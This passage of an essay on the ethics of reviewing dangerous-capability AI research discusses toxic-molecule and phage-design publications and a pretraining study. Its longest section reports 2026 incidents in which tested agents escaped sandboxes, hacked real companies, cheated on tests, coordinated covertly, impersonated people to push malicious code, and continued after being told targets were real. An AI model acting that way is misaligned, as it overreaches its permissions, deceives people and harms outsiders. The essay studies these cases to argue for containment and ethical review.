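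Shevlane and Dafoe object that misuse of AI often exploits a social habit instead of a software flaw. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. The attack worked because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that no software update can change. A system for detecting fake voices might have to monitor private calls, and would sometimes flag innocent ones. Warning the public helps a little, but can also make people distrust true information. The problem isn't limited to AI. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and said the only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system. Cases like these belong near the bottom of the table, where the defence comes very late or never.

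Shevlane and Dafoe conclude tentatively that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They support this with examples and reasoning, not a count of past publications and their effects, so the size of the fraction is a judgement. They also leave out the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and public scrutiny of laboratories, which could make a paper worth publishing even if they are right about security.

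Shevlane and Dafoe's argument depends on defences being slow or costly, which varies a great deal within AI. If researchers find a way past the safeguards of a model that a company runs on its own servers, the company can change the model or its filters for every user at once. Shevlane and Dafoe say that publication is more likely to help defenders when one party can impose a fix centrally. Publishing the same finding about a model whose weights are public would be much more dangerous, because the developer can't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

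Whether the usual rule applies to the university team's study depends on how the agent gets into the mock company. If it uses an unknown flaw in a commercial program, the rule applies, and the team should tell the maker and wait for a patch. If it uses weak passwords and software that nobody has updated, the defences already exist and companies haven't used them. Publication might alarm some companies into action, but it can't produce a new patch. The lessons of computer security therefore don't hold for every study in that field, though they can hold for some findings about AI. The board would learn more by asking who could fix the weakness, and how soon, than by asking which field the study belongs to.

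### The 40,000 molecules

Two well-known studies show how much the estimate depends on which output a reviewer looks at. The first began when Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, asked the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to give a conference talk on how AI used to find drugs might be misused. The company's own drug-finding software, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and normally avoids those it predicts to be toxic. For the talk, the researchers had it look for toxic ones instead.

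In 2022, Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins described in *Nature Machine Intelligence* an exercise in which software took less than six hours to generate 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. These included the nerve agent VX, several other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the software predicted to be more toxic than publicly known chemical weapons.

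Later accounts tend to drop the word "predicted". Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) reported that the researchers had coaxed an AI into producing "40,000 toxic molecules". The researchers had a list of structures with estimated toxicities, and the original paper claims only that many of the molecules were predicted to be more toxic than VX. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* was more careful and called the new substances "potentially toxic". The researchers are partly to blame for the exaggeration because they called their exercise a "computational proof of concept for making biochemical weapons", which is more than a list of predictions can prove.

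The published article left out the details of the method, although the peer reviewers could see them. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a later set of slides, Ekins recalls that Spiez Laboratory approved the text before submission, and that the editor and reviewers made further cuts to what he and his co-authors had already trimmed. Publication took five months, and the article came out by accident before anyone had told the authors.

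This was a serious attempt to limit the data hazard, but anyone could still read the idea. According to Scientific American, the work needed only a bit of programming, open-source data and a 2015 Mac. A skilled chemist with some programming experience might have rebuilt the method without the missing details. Withholding them mainly hindered less skilled people, who would also struggle to make anything on the list.

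von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the fear unreasonable, since the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. In terms of the formula, he is saying that the change in the chance of success is close to zero. This is persuasive for most would-be poisoners. Someone who can make a nerve agent has known ones to choose from, and someone who can't gains little from a new structure. It is less persuasive for a government with its own chemists that wants a compound inspectors don't know about.

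The article's largest effect was probably the attention it drew. Ekins lists a meeting with White House officials, a telephone call from the FBI, and coverage by the *Washington Post*, the BBC and many others. Much of this was useful because it made officials and chemists think about misuse that the company had not considered before the invitation. But everyone else who saw the coverage also learned that such misuse was possible. Ekins credits publication with increasing engagement on the problem but still asks whether the article should have been published.

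### The designed bacteriophages

King and colleagues' bacteriophages are stronger evidence of a capability, because the team built the viruses it designed and 16 of them worked. The team posted a preprint in 2025, and *Science* later published the study. They used Evo, a family of models that learn patterns in DNA much as a language model learns patterns in text. Their template was ΦX174, a very small virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli* and that biologists have studied for decades.

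The 16 sequences themselves pose little hazard. Bacteriophages don't infect people, so the severity term for human disease is close to zero, and the phages may even help doctors treat infections. The method deserves a reviewer's attention, though, because somebody might apply it to a virus that infects people.

Before anyone used Evo to design a bacteriophage, its developers had tried to limit this risk by leaving out of the training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. The models therefore had little chance to learn how a human virus is put together. MegaSyn's users withheld details of a method that already worked for a dangerous purpose, whereas Evo's developers tried to make their tool work badly for one. That let other researchers publish a useful application without giving every reader a tool for designing human viruses.

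This protection is limited because Evo's weights are public, and a skilled group could in principle train the models further on the data the developers left out. That would take data, computing power and expertise, so the omission shrinks the Goldilocks zone without emptying it, though it is hard to say by how much. Success with a tiny and unusually well-understood virus doesn't establish that the same method would work for a larger one that infects people. If it did work, the harm could be enormous, and a vaccine would take far longer to develop than a software patch. A reviewer might therefore approve releasing these sequences but hesitate over a model trained on human viruses.

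### Text that later models learn from

Developers train language models on web text that includes published research, news and fiction about machines that deceive their makers. A model may learn from this text how an AI is expected to behave. This resembles Bostrom's "template hazard", in which people unintentionally copy a bad role model.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens. They trained several fairly small language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of words) and varied only the material about AI. For some models they added computer-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly or well. They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with a choice between an acceptable act and a harmful but tempting one, such as secretly making a successor loyal to itself. The added documents described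 situations like those in the scenarios drawn from articles, but none matched the scenarios drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful act.

| Training text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

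The effect of adding documents with bad examples matters most to someone deciding whether to publish a study of AI deception, and it is weak. The team wrote an average of 2,780 such documents for each article scenario, but the result changed by only six points, and it didn't change on the textbook scenarios. At that rate, one more paper about a deceptive model would make no measurable difference.

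Removing the discussion of AI had a larger effect, which suggests that the existing text does some harm. But the filter flagged more than 9% of the main training data, including general discussion of AI and science fiction about evil machines, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from safety research.

Companies also train their models further before release to make them helpful and safe. When Tice and colleagues did something similar, the model first trained on text about badly behaved AI chose the harmful act less often than the one first trained on ordinary text. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct it. However, when they added the bad examples only towards the end of the initial training, the increase in harmful choices persisted after the further training.

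These findings are fragile. Geodesic Research, the group behind the study, had reported the opposite in an earlier post. In that version, after further training, the model with the bad examples chose the harmful act 60% of the time, against 46% for the ordinary one. It used about 560,000 added documents, compared with nearly 15 million in the later paper. The group also withdrew a separate finding about the effects of retraining the finished models, and said it had been "mostly reading tea leaves". Because of the cost, the researchers could not repeat the training to see how much the results vary by chance.

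Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* says later training removes most, but not all, of the effect. That fits the models that saw the bad examples late, but not the paper's main comparison. Forethought also suggests that models may learn from writing that names them, so a widely read report on Claude's misbehaviour might influence later versions of Claude. This is plausible, but the experiment tested only writing about AI systems in general.

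There is some evidence from Claude, a commercial model. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that its blackmail in tests came largely from expectations it had learned in its initial training, which its safety training had failed to override. The model misbehaved more when they gave the AI in a test scenario a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about admirable AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers think the bad expectations most likely came from science fiction. They did not test this by removing the fiction, and they don't blame published research.

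Unusually, the developer can defend against this harm without outside help, before anyone uses the model. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and that adding them late in training still gave most of the benefit. A company could do the same without asking any researcher to withhold a paper.

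## Estimating the harm a study could do while it runs

The university team's agent could do damage before anybody reads the paper. Its commands are real, though the team may call the study a simulation because the company being attacked doesn't exist. The board therefore has to find out what those commands could reach, how likely the agent is to send them there, and who would notice if it did.

In 2026 several organisations discovered that agents being tested had attacked real companies or tried to deceive real people. A board can learn a lot from these cases about how such tests go wrong, but less about how often they do.

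### What happened in 2026

The incidents started in different ways, though Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people have lumped them together. OpenAI's agents found a way out of a sandbox. Tests of models from Anthropic and Meta were accidentally connected to the internet. AISI had deliberately connected its agents, and some of them used the connection for things nobody had asked them to do.

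OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents had fewer safeguards than the company's public products and no permission to use the internet. They had not been told to work alone, but nobody had given them a way to communicate. The agents found previously unknown flaws in a shared internal service, which let them exchange messages and get online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, mostly to try to cheat on the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets.

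OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents, and agents reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. The company did not link its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

AISI's sandbox, by contrast, held. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. The institute wanted to measure what a capable attacker with internet access could do. From 25 to 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's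 maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its evaluation runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, across six runs, models broke into the systems of three real organisations in total. Anthropic had told the models in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that supplied the test environment.

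In four of the six runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the model attacked the real company and reached several hundred rows of its production data. In another run, the model put a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The earliest incidents happened in April, but the two organisations Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing when it contacted them in late July.

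Irregular's tests of Meta and OpenAI models also went wrong. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that, according to Meta, a misconfiguration by Irregular gave one of its models internet access and the model exploited a weakness in another organisation's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model also changed the company's internal systems. An OpenAI model, in an incident separate from the Hugging Face break-in, attacked a real website that had the same name as a fictional company. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* cites a source who blamed ambiguity between the developers and the testers about how the internet-enabled tests were supposed to run.

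In the latest case, in October, the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents the impossible task of obtaining official answers to non-existent problems from a mathematics test owned by the research organisation Epoch AI. It also told them repeatedly never to give up. About 40 agents probed Epoch's live website, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian-language account. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents returned to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch could not confirm. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports three events, in which agents also impersonated its staff but accessed no private data.

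Trajectory's study was an alignment evaluation, not a hacking test, so a board can't tell dangerous studies from safe ones by their subject. It also can't rely on a team's belief that everything in a test is fictional. Anthropic and Irregular both believed this, and the models' written reasoning mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In every case, the board would have needed to know whether the machine running the agent could reach the outside world.

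### What the figures can support

The expected harm from running a study has three parts, much like the harm from publishing it:

expected harm = number of runs × chance that a run harms an outsider × severity of that harm

AISI's tests are the best source for the middle term, because the institute reported both the number of bad runs and the total. Models misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 4% to 14%. The rate varied widely between models. AISI's figures imply that Anthropic's Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models did not misbehave in any of their combined 44 runs.

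Those 44 clean runs are weaker evidence of safety than they look. If nothing goes wrong in *n* runs, the true rate of problems could still be as high as about 3/*n* by the same 95% standard, which is nearly 7% for 44 runs. Even if all 122 of AISI's runs had been clean, the rate could still have been as high as about 2.5%.

A small risk per run also adds up over many runs. If each run independently has a chance *p* of going wrong, the chance that at least one of *n* runs goes wrong is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

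| Chance per run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| 2.5% | 22% | 92% | over 99% |
| 8% | 57% | over 99% | over 99% |

Suppose the university team plans 1,000 runs but first wants to show that the incident rate is below 0.1%. It would need about 3,000 runs without an incident. Unless those runs took place in a closed environment, each one would expose outsiders to the danger the team was trying to measure.

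Lipsitch and Galvani used the same formula for virus laboratories, but they had records of infections and a known amount of laboratory work to start from. AI testing has hardly any such records. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), from the independent evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, but nobody can calculate a rate from these without knowing how many runs went normally. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how aviation, healthcare and industry collect reports of both accidents and near misses. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to track their incidents systematically. Until they do, a board will mostly see the tests that went badly enough to make the news.

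The runs were not independent either. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity. In a more extreme case at OpenAI, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the company had launched tens of thousands of agents meant to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of those 700 joined because others had already started.

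When agents copy one another, the usual interval for the rate of bad runs is too narrow. Suppose, as an invented example, that 122 runs came in about a dozen batches, and every agent in a batch copied the first. Ten bad runs would then amount to one bad batch out of 12, and the interval would run from about 1% to over 35%. The expected number of bad runs stays the same, but they happen together. A team might see nothing wrong for months and then have to stop hundreds of misbehaving agents at once, which is much harder than stopping one.

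Counting the companies affected also overstates the evidence. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each reported a misconfigured test, but all of those tests involved the same supplier, Irregular. One supplier's mistake affecting three developers is weaker evidence of a general problem than three separate mistakes would be. Four of Anthropic's six runs also shared a single cause, the same clash of names.

### Why one study's rate doesn't fit another

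Anthropic's figures are a reason not to apply AISI's 8% to the university team. Anthropic found six bad runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, which is nearly 2,000 times lower than AISI's rate. Anthropic's models weren't 2,000 times safer; the company searched a huge collection of runs and does not report how many had a live connection, whereas all of AISI's did. Anthropic's six were also all successful break-ins, while AISI's ten include failed attempts.

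A model's instructions and surrounding software can also affect how likely it is to cause harm. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would compromise infrastructure while doing ExploitGym tasks. Giving the model the standing instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. The university team will use its own prompts and tools, so it can't assume that either the lower or the higher rate applies to its study.

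The difficulty of the tasks also affects how much harm a study could do. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of them may have had no solution. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed with one another during the attack. AISI found that some of its prompts wrongly led agents to think they couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. A study full of impossible tasks may therefore be much riskier than one with the same model and solvable tasks, although AISI's agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed.

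Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic later replayed the AISI incident by restarting models from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The replays are good evidence that the models differ, because all of them faced much the same situation. But the 83% rate leaves out runs that never reached that point, so it could easily mislead as an estimate of how often a full run leads to an attack.

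*The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, warns against reading 10 in 122 as a failure rate for AI products, which normally run with safeguards that AISI had switched off. The warning is correct, but it is less reassuring for a board than for users of those products, because the university team also plans to elicit the most its model can do. Its study will therefore resemble AISI's tests more than ordinary use.

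Severity is the hardest part to estimate. The damage disclosed so far consists of stolen credentials, some exposed data, altered systems and a lot of repair work, with no reported injuries. But neither the researchers nor the agents had much control over who was affected. One of the 15 systems that ran the malicious package belonged to a security company, and Anthropic says the model didn't know that the company existed. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that similar events could easily occur in financial markets. No such event has happened there, and a university's weaker model would be less likely to cause one, but a few incidents with modest damage don't rule out a rare one that is far worse.

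### Were these just engineering failures?

Many people in the field would accept most of this and still oppose reducing the number of studies. They think the tests were reasonable but the engineering was bad, so the remedy is better containment. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, says in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that the company probably should have cut the test environment off from the rest of the world. Anthropic describes its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment. Willison (2026), a programmer, found AISI's result "entirely unsurprising", given that the institute had connected the agents to the internet and disabled the filters.

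This is persuasive for the misconfigured tests. Somebody could have checked whether the machines were online before the first run, which takes very little time and doesn't compromise the study. Better monitoring might have limited the damage at OpenAI too. The company had tools that read a model's written reasoning and flag bad behaviour, but it wasn't using them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have caught the activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Martin goes further and says that nobody should test without monitoring. Lack of monitoring was the one failure he found in all the cases.

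The OpenAI case fits the engineering explanation less well. The company had tested its sandbox and believed it worked, but the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. OpenAI rebuilt the shared service in early July without yet understanding how the agents had been using it, and by 8 July the agents had regained internet access and set up a new way to communicate. An engineer can fix a known flaw, but a capable agent under test may be better than the engineer at finding the next one. A reviewer should therefore give less credit to a sandbox that depends on flawless software than to a machine with no physical connection.

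Monitoring has limits as well. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) describes another 2026 case in which an agent in a monitored training sandbox reached an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A later review found similar cases that the monitor had rated as less serious than they were. An alert is useful only if somebody has the authority to stop the run and does so, and OpenAI's ignored alert of 27 June shows that this doesn't always happen.

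Researchers also disagree about whether the models themselves were at fault. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, replied in effect that the agents kept choosing routes their operators had not authorised, and that this happened at several developers with billions of dollars at stake in preventing it.

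The evidence is mixed. Anthropic's models were mistaken about where they were, and its most recent one stopped when it worked out that a target was real. An older one, Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and carried on. Kumari reports that, in AISI's later investigation, Mythos 5 continued even after it was repeatedly informed that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. Mitchell's account fits a model that thinks everything is a game, but it fits less well once the model has been corrected, so a board shouldn't assume that clear instructions will be enough.

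The engineering reply is a good argument against stopping dangerous-capability tests in general, because many of them could run safely with better precautions, but it doesn't justify the board approving a study that lacks those precautions. Anthropic accepts that testing a model without its normal safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Containment is therefore a condition of the study being ethical, much as sterile equipment is for surgery, and a team that plans to improve its containment should delay the study until it has done so.

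The condition is strict because the risk can fall on people who never agreed to it. A participant in a medical trial can weigh the danger and refuse, but the owner of a website that an agent attacks by mistake has no such choice, gains nothing directly and may never find out. A team can reasonably put its own computers at risk for what it might learn, but it has much less right to impose a risk on strangers.

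AISI's response is a reasonable guide to what the condition involves. The institute now requires a positive reason for internet access, watches evaluations as they run so it can block out-of-scope actions, and checks that tasks can be solved the intended way. It also wants evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its remit. Given the confusion at Irregular, a board should also require one named person to confirm, before the first run, which outside machines the agent can reach.

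How well the university team can isolate its study depends largely on where the model runs. If the researchers can download the model's weights, they can run everything on a computer with no connection to anything else. A commercial model runs on its owner's servers, so they would have to keep a connection open. They can restrict that connection to the provider and keep the hacking tools on a separate machine, but the study still wouldn't be isolated. Cutting off internet access may also make the test less realistic, which is why AISI left it open. AISI later studied the same kind of attack in a full simulation, so realism doesn't always require the real internet.

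### Studies that carry little of this risk

Most computational studies of dangerous capabilities don't need an elaborate estimate of the harm they could do while running. A question set gives the model no tools to act with, even if it is run 10,000 times. Repeated runs raise the total risk only if each run has some chance of causing harm.

Many simulated societies do no harm while they run. If the characters can only exchange messages through a program that records them, a simulated war can't affect a real country. But if a researcher gives the characters a web browser, perhaps so that they can read the news, they may be able to affect the world outside the simulation. Software that designs molecules or genomes also does no harm while it runs, unless somebody has connected it to an agent that can place orders or to equipment that can make the product.

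Weak models are usually safe to study in closed environments, even when the behaviour under study is frightening. For example, researchers might train a small model to deceive an even weaker overseer and watch what happens when the overseer makes a mistake. They would learn something about deception from a model too incompetent to threaten anybody. The closed environment matters too, because a weak agent with an internet connection can still cause trouble. Anthropic's models did so with basic methods such as trying weak passwords.

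Model organisms, which researchers deliberately train to have a harmful trait, add a danger of their own. Teams ask how likely an ordinary model is to misbehave, but they already know that a model organism does, so they must ask what harm it could do. A strong model trained to deceive its overseers and given tools and a network connection would have both the trait and the means to act on it, and researchers could put little trust in its answers to their safety checks.

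A model may also learn a broader trait than its training examples show, as Turner and colleagues' models did, so a team can't assume that a model trained to write insecure code will do nothing else wrong. A sensible precaution is to study the trait in the weakest model that shows it, and to test what else has changed before giving the model any tools.

Models can also have this problem without being deliberately trained to have it. OpenAI found that one training run had accidentally rewarded agents for probing and exploiting their environment, and that this may have made the model behind the Hugging Face attack more inclined to do the same. Researchers who build a model organism at least know what to look for and have a reason to contain it.

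### People drawn into a test

The AISI incident affected people who had nothing to do with the research. The maintainer received messages from invented colleagues, and other people received deceptive emails and files. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in their own isolated environment. GitHub, the website that hosts the project, later notified the users the agents had contacted.

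If an American university had run this test, its human-subjects board would probably not have counted any of them as subjects, because the researchers weren't trying to obtain information from them. But the agents did to them roughly what a psychologist would need permission to do in a study of deception, so the reasons for protecting subjects still apply. The agent should therefore have no means of contacting anyone who hasn't agreed to take part. A team that discovers a breach should promptly tell the people affected, so that they can change their passwords and stop trusting the fake identities.

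Some studies recruit people, for instance to test whether an AI system can persuade or deceive them. These participants can give consent, and the researchers can explain afterwards what was false, so ordinary research ethics already covers most of the problem.

### Could a study harm the AI system itself?

A more speculative concern is that a study could harm the AI systems it tests. If a system can have experiences that are good or bad for it, threatening it with shutdown or running thousands of copies of it on hopeless tasks might harm it. Habdank proposes experiments on whether a constructed worldview makes AI systems behave better, and one of the ethical questions he addresses is what the experimenters owe the models.

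The worry also applies to simulated people. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) reproduced several classic experiments with language models in place of participants. One was Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, in which an experimenter instructs a participant to give another person what seem to be increasingly strong electric shocks. A program supplied the script, including the victim pounding on the wall, and the model wrote what a participant with a given name did next. The study also included a new scenario, in case the model had memorised the original. The largest model's results were consistent with those from humans.

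The obvious advantage of simulated participants is that no human being has to believe that he is torturing somebody. Whether anyone else suffers depends on whether a character in a generated text can feel anything, and humanlike behaviour is poor evidence that it can. A model trained on human writing would produce a plausible account of distress whether or not there was any. A simulated participant is even less likely to feel anything than the model, since it exists only as a name and a few paragraphs that the model is completing. But nobody has a reliable test for experience in an AI system, so the possibility deserves some weight, particularly when a study runs the same scenario thousands of times.

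For now, possible harm to the AI system itself should count for little compared with the harm to a company whose data an agent has stolen. The weighting may not matter much in practice, because some precautions reduce both kinds of harm. Avoiding pointless repetition leaves fewer chances for something to go wrong and reduces any burden on the system. Letting an agent report that a task is impossible and stop would be kinder to it, if kindness means anything here. It would also have removed a condition that helped drive agents at OpenAI, AISI and Trajectory Labs towards other people's computers.

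## Asking what the study is worth and whether a safer one would do

Good containment reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk of the university team's study, so the board also needs to know what benefit the study would have. Research on dangerous capabilities is useful mostly when it changes what people do. A developer may add safeguards to a model, a network's owner may fix a weakness, or an official may stop worrying about a danger that turns out to be small. If no result could lead anybody to act differently, the study would have little benefit to justify even a small risk.

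### Decisions a study can change

The most direct effect is on the release of a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the day Astra was released, reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach the level of hacking ability its safety framework calls Critical. Such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by isolating Astra more strictly, encrypting stored copies, monitoring its use of tools and pausing internal work that did not meet the new rules. An evaluation can also stop a release. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico reports in *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* that OpenAI suspended the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over the kind of behaviour that AISI had found in simulations of Astra.

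Other results guide defenders. In December 2026, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models took it over in every run they completed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used the result to press organisations to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days and to take offline any old systems they can't monitor. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports that the centre admitted only the urgency of this advice was new. The benefit therefore depends on organisations now following advice they had already heard.

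In a study of open-weight protein models, AISI found in October 2026 that leaving hazardous material out of the training data works as a safeguard, but that fine-tuning may undo it. Developers of tools like Evo can use that finding when deciding whether to publish a model's weights.

Correcting a false alarm is harder. The laboratory trial in which mid-2025 models gave novices no significant help is evidence against one specific fear, but it can't show that a model lacks an ability altogether. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test sets only a lower bound on what a model can do, because better elicitation may always reveal more. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of memory flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt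 and all of them when allowed several attempts.

By this standard, the university team's study looks rather weak. If the mock company has bad passwords and old software, the fixes are already well known, and AISI has already shown that leading models can break into much harder targets. The study would be worth more if it tested something a real decision depends on, such as whether a defence small companies can afford would stop the agent. The board could ask the team to name someone whose decision the study might change, and to say which result would change it.

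Scientists may object that nobody can predict which decisions basic research will affect. Barnett and Thiergart count improvements in the science of AI among the benefits of evaluations, along with evidence that all sides of a policy debate can refer to. The objection is a good reason to accept a vague answer from a team whose study is nearly harmless, but a poor one for letting strangers bear a substantial risk.

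### Putting a value on information

Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, set out a simple model of the trade-off. They had machine learning in general in mind, and one of their examples is Tesla's testing of self-driving cars on public roads. For each evaluation *a* that a team could run, they define its utility *u* as

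u(a) = E[information gain] − E[ethical harm] − E[cost]

The E stands for expected value, because a team can only forecast these quantities before it runs the test. Ethical harm is a weighted sum of harms to different values, such as privacy and fairness, and the weights reflect how much the team or its regulator cares about each. The best evaluation is the option with the highest utility. Gupta and colleagues offer the model to raise difficult questions, and don't claim the numbers are easy to fill in.

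The model ranks evaluations against one another, so a risky study has to rank above the safer ones, which is a stricter test than doing more good than harm. But the model doesn't specify how to measure information and harm in the same units. Decision theorists do this by estimating how much better someone's decisions would be with the information than without it.

In an example with invented figures, a company can release a model now or first add a safeguard that costs $10 million. A dangerous model would do $100 million of damage without the safeguard and none with it. The company can run a test that catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags 10% of harmless ones.

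Suppose the model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it without the safeguard would do $20 million of damage on average, so without the test, the company should pay $10 million for the safeguard. With the test, it pays only if the test flags the model. That happens 26% of the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), so the safeguard costs $2.6 million on average. There is also a 2% chance that the model is dangerous and the test misses it, which adds $2 million on average. The total is $4.6 million instead of $10 million, so the test is worth $5.4 million.

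| Chance the model is dangerous | Best choice without the test | Expected loss without the test | Expected loss with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Release | $5.0m | $1.9m | $3.1m |
| 20% | Add the safeguard | $10.0m | $4.6m | $5.4m |
| 60% | Add the safeguard | $10.0m | $10.0m | 0 |

If a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, the test is valuable because it catches dangerous models that the company would otherwise have released. At 20%, it is valuable only because it can save the company from paying for a safeguard that most such models don't need. At 60%, the test is just as accurate but worth nothing, because even a clean result would leave a 14% chance of danger and the company should add the safeguard either way. The test would also be worthless at any of these odds if the company had already decided what to do.

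Now suppose that the test costs $0.5 million to run and has a 10% chance of causing an accident that does $20 million of damage to outsiders. The expected harm is $2 million, which leaves a net benefit of $2.9 million at 20% and a net loss of $2.5 million at 60%. Even a net benefit doesn't settle whether the test should be run, because the company keeps the savings while outsiders bear the damage. Gupta and colleagues also warn that two evaluations can have the same expected harm but distribute it very differently, which an average hides.

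### Could a safer study do the same good?

A stricter test comes from the dispute over gain-of-function research. In *The ethics of biosafety considerations in gain-of-function research*, Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson (2015) start from the Nuremberg Code, a set of rules for experiments on people that followed the trial of Nazi doctors. The Code requires "fruitful results for the good of society, unprocurable by other methods", and a risk in proportion to the humanitarian benefit. These rules are meant to protect the people in an experiment, but Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson argue that the same principles should apply to research with no human subjects if an accident could threaten the public.

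They wrote about laboratory-made influenza, which could do far more harm than any hacking test has done so far. But their reasoning depends on who bears the risk, so it also applies to the owner of a website that an agent attacks by mistake. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the dispute, explains that they would apply the principle by having reviewers judge a dangerous experiment on its marginal benefit, meaning how much more it would achieve than safer approaches. Even a very beneficial study can fail this test if a safer one would do nearly as much good.

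The result depends heavily on how a team describes its question. Only one experiment can answer "Can this model, with these tools, break into this network?", and any study described that narrowly looks irreplaceable. Evans criticises American policy on this point in his later article. The policy's test was whether another experiment could replace the risky one, which left out the possibility that a different experiment may serve the same values. If the university team hopes to protect small companies, it could survey how many of them leave known weaknesses unrepaired. The survey wouldn't measure the model's skill, but it might protect more companies.

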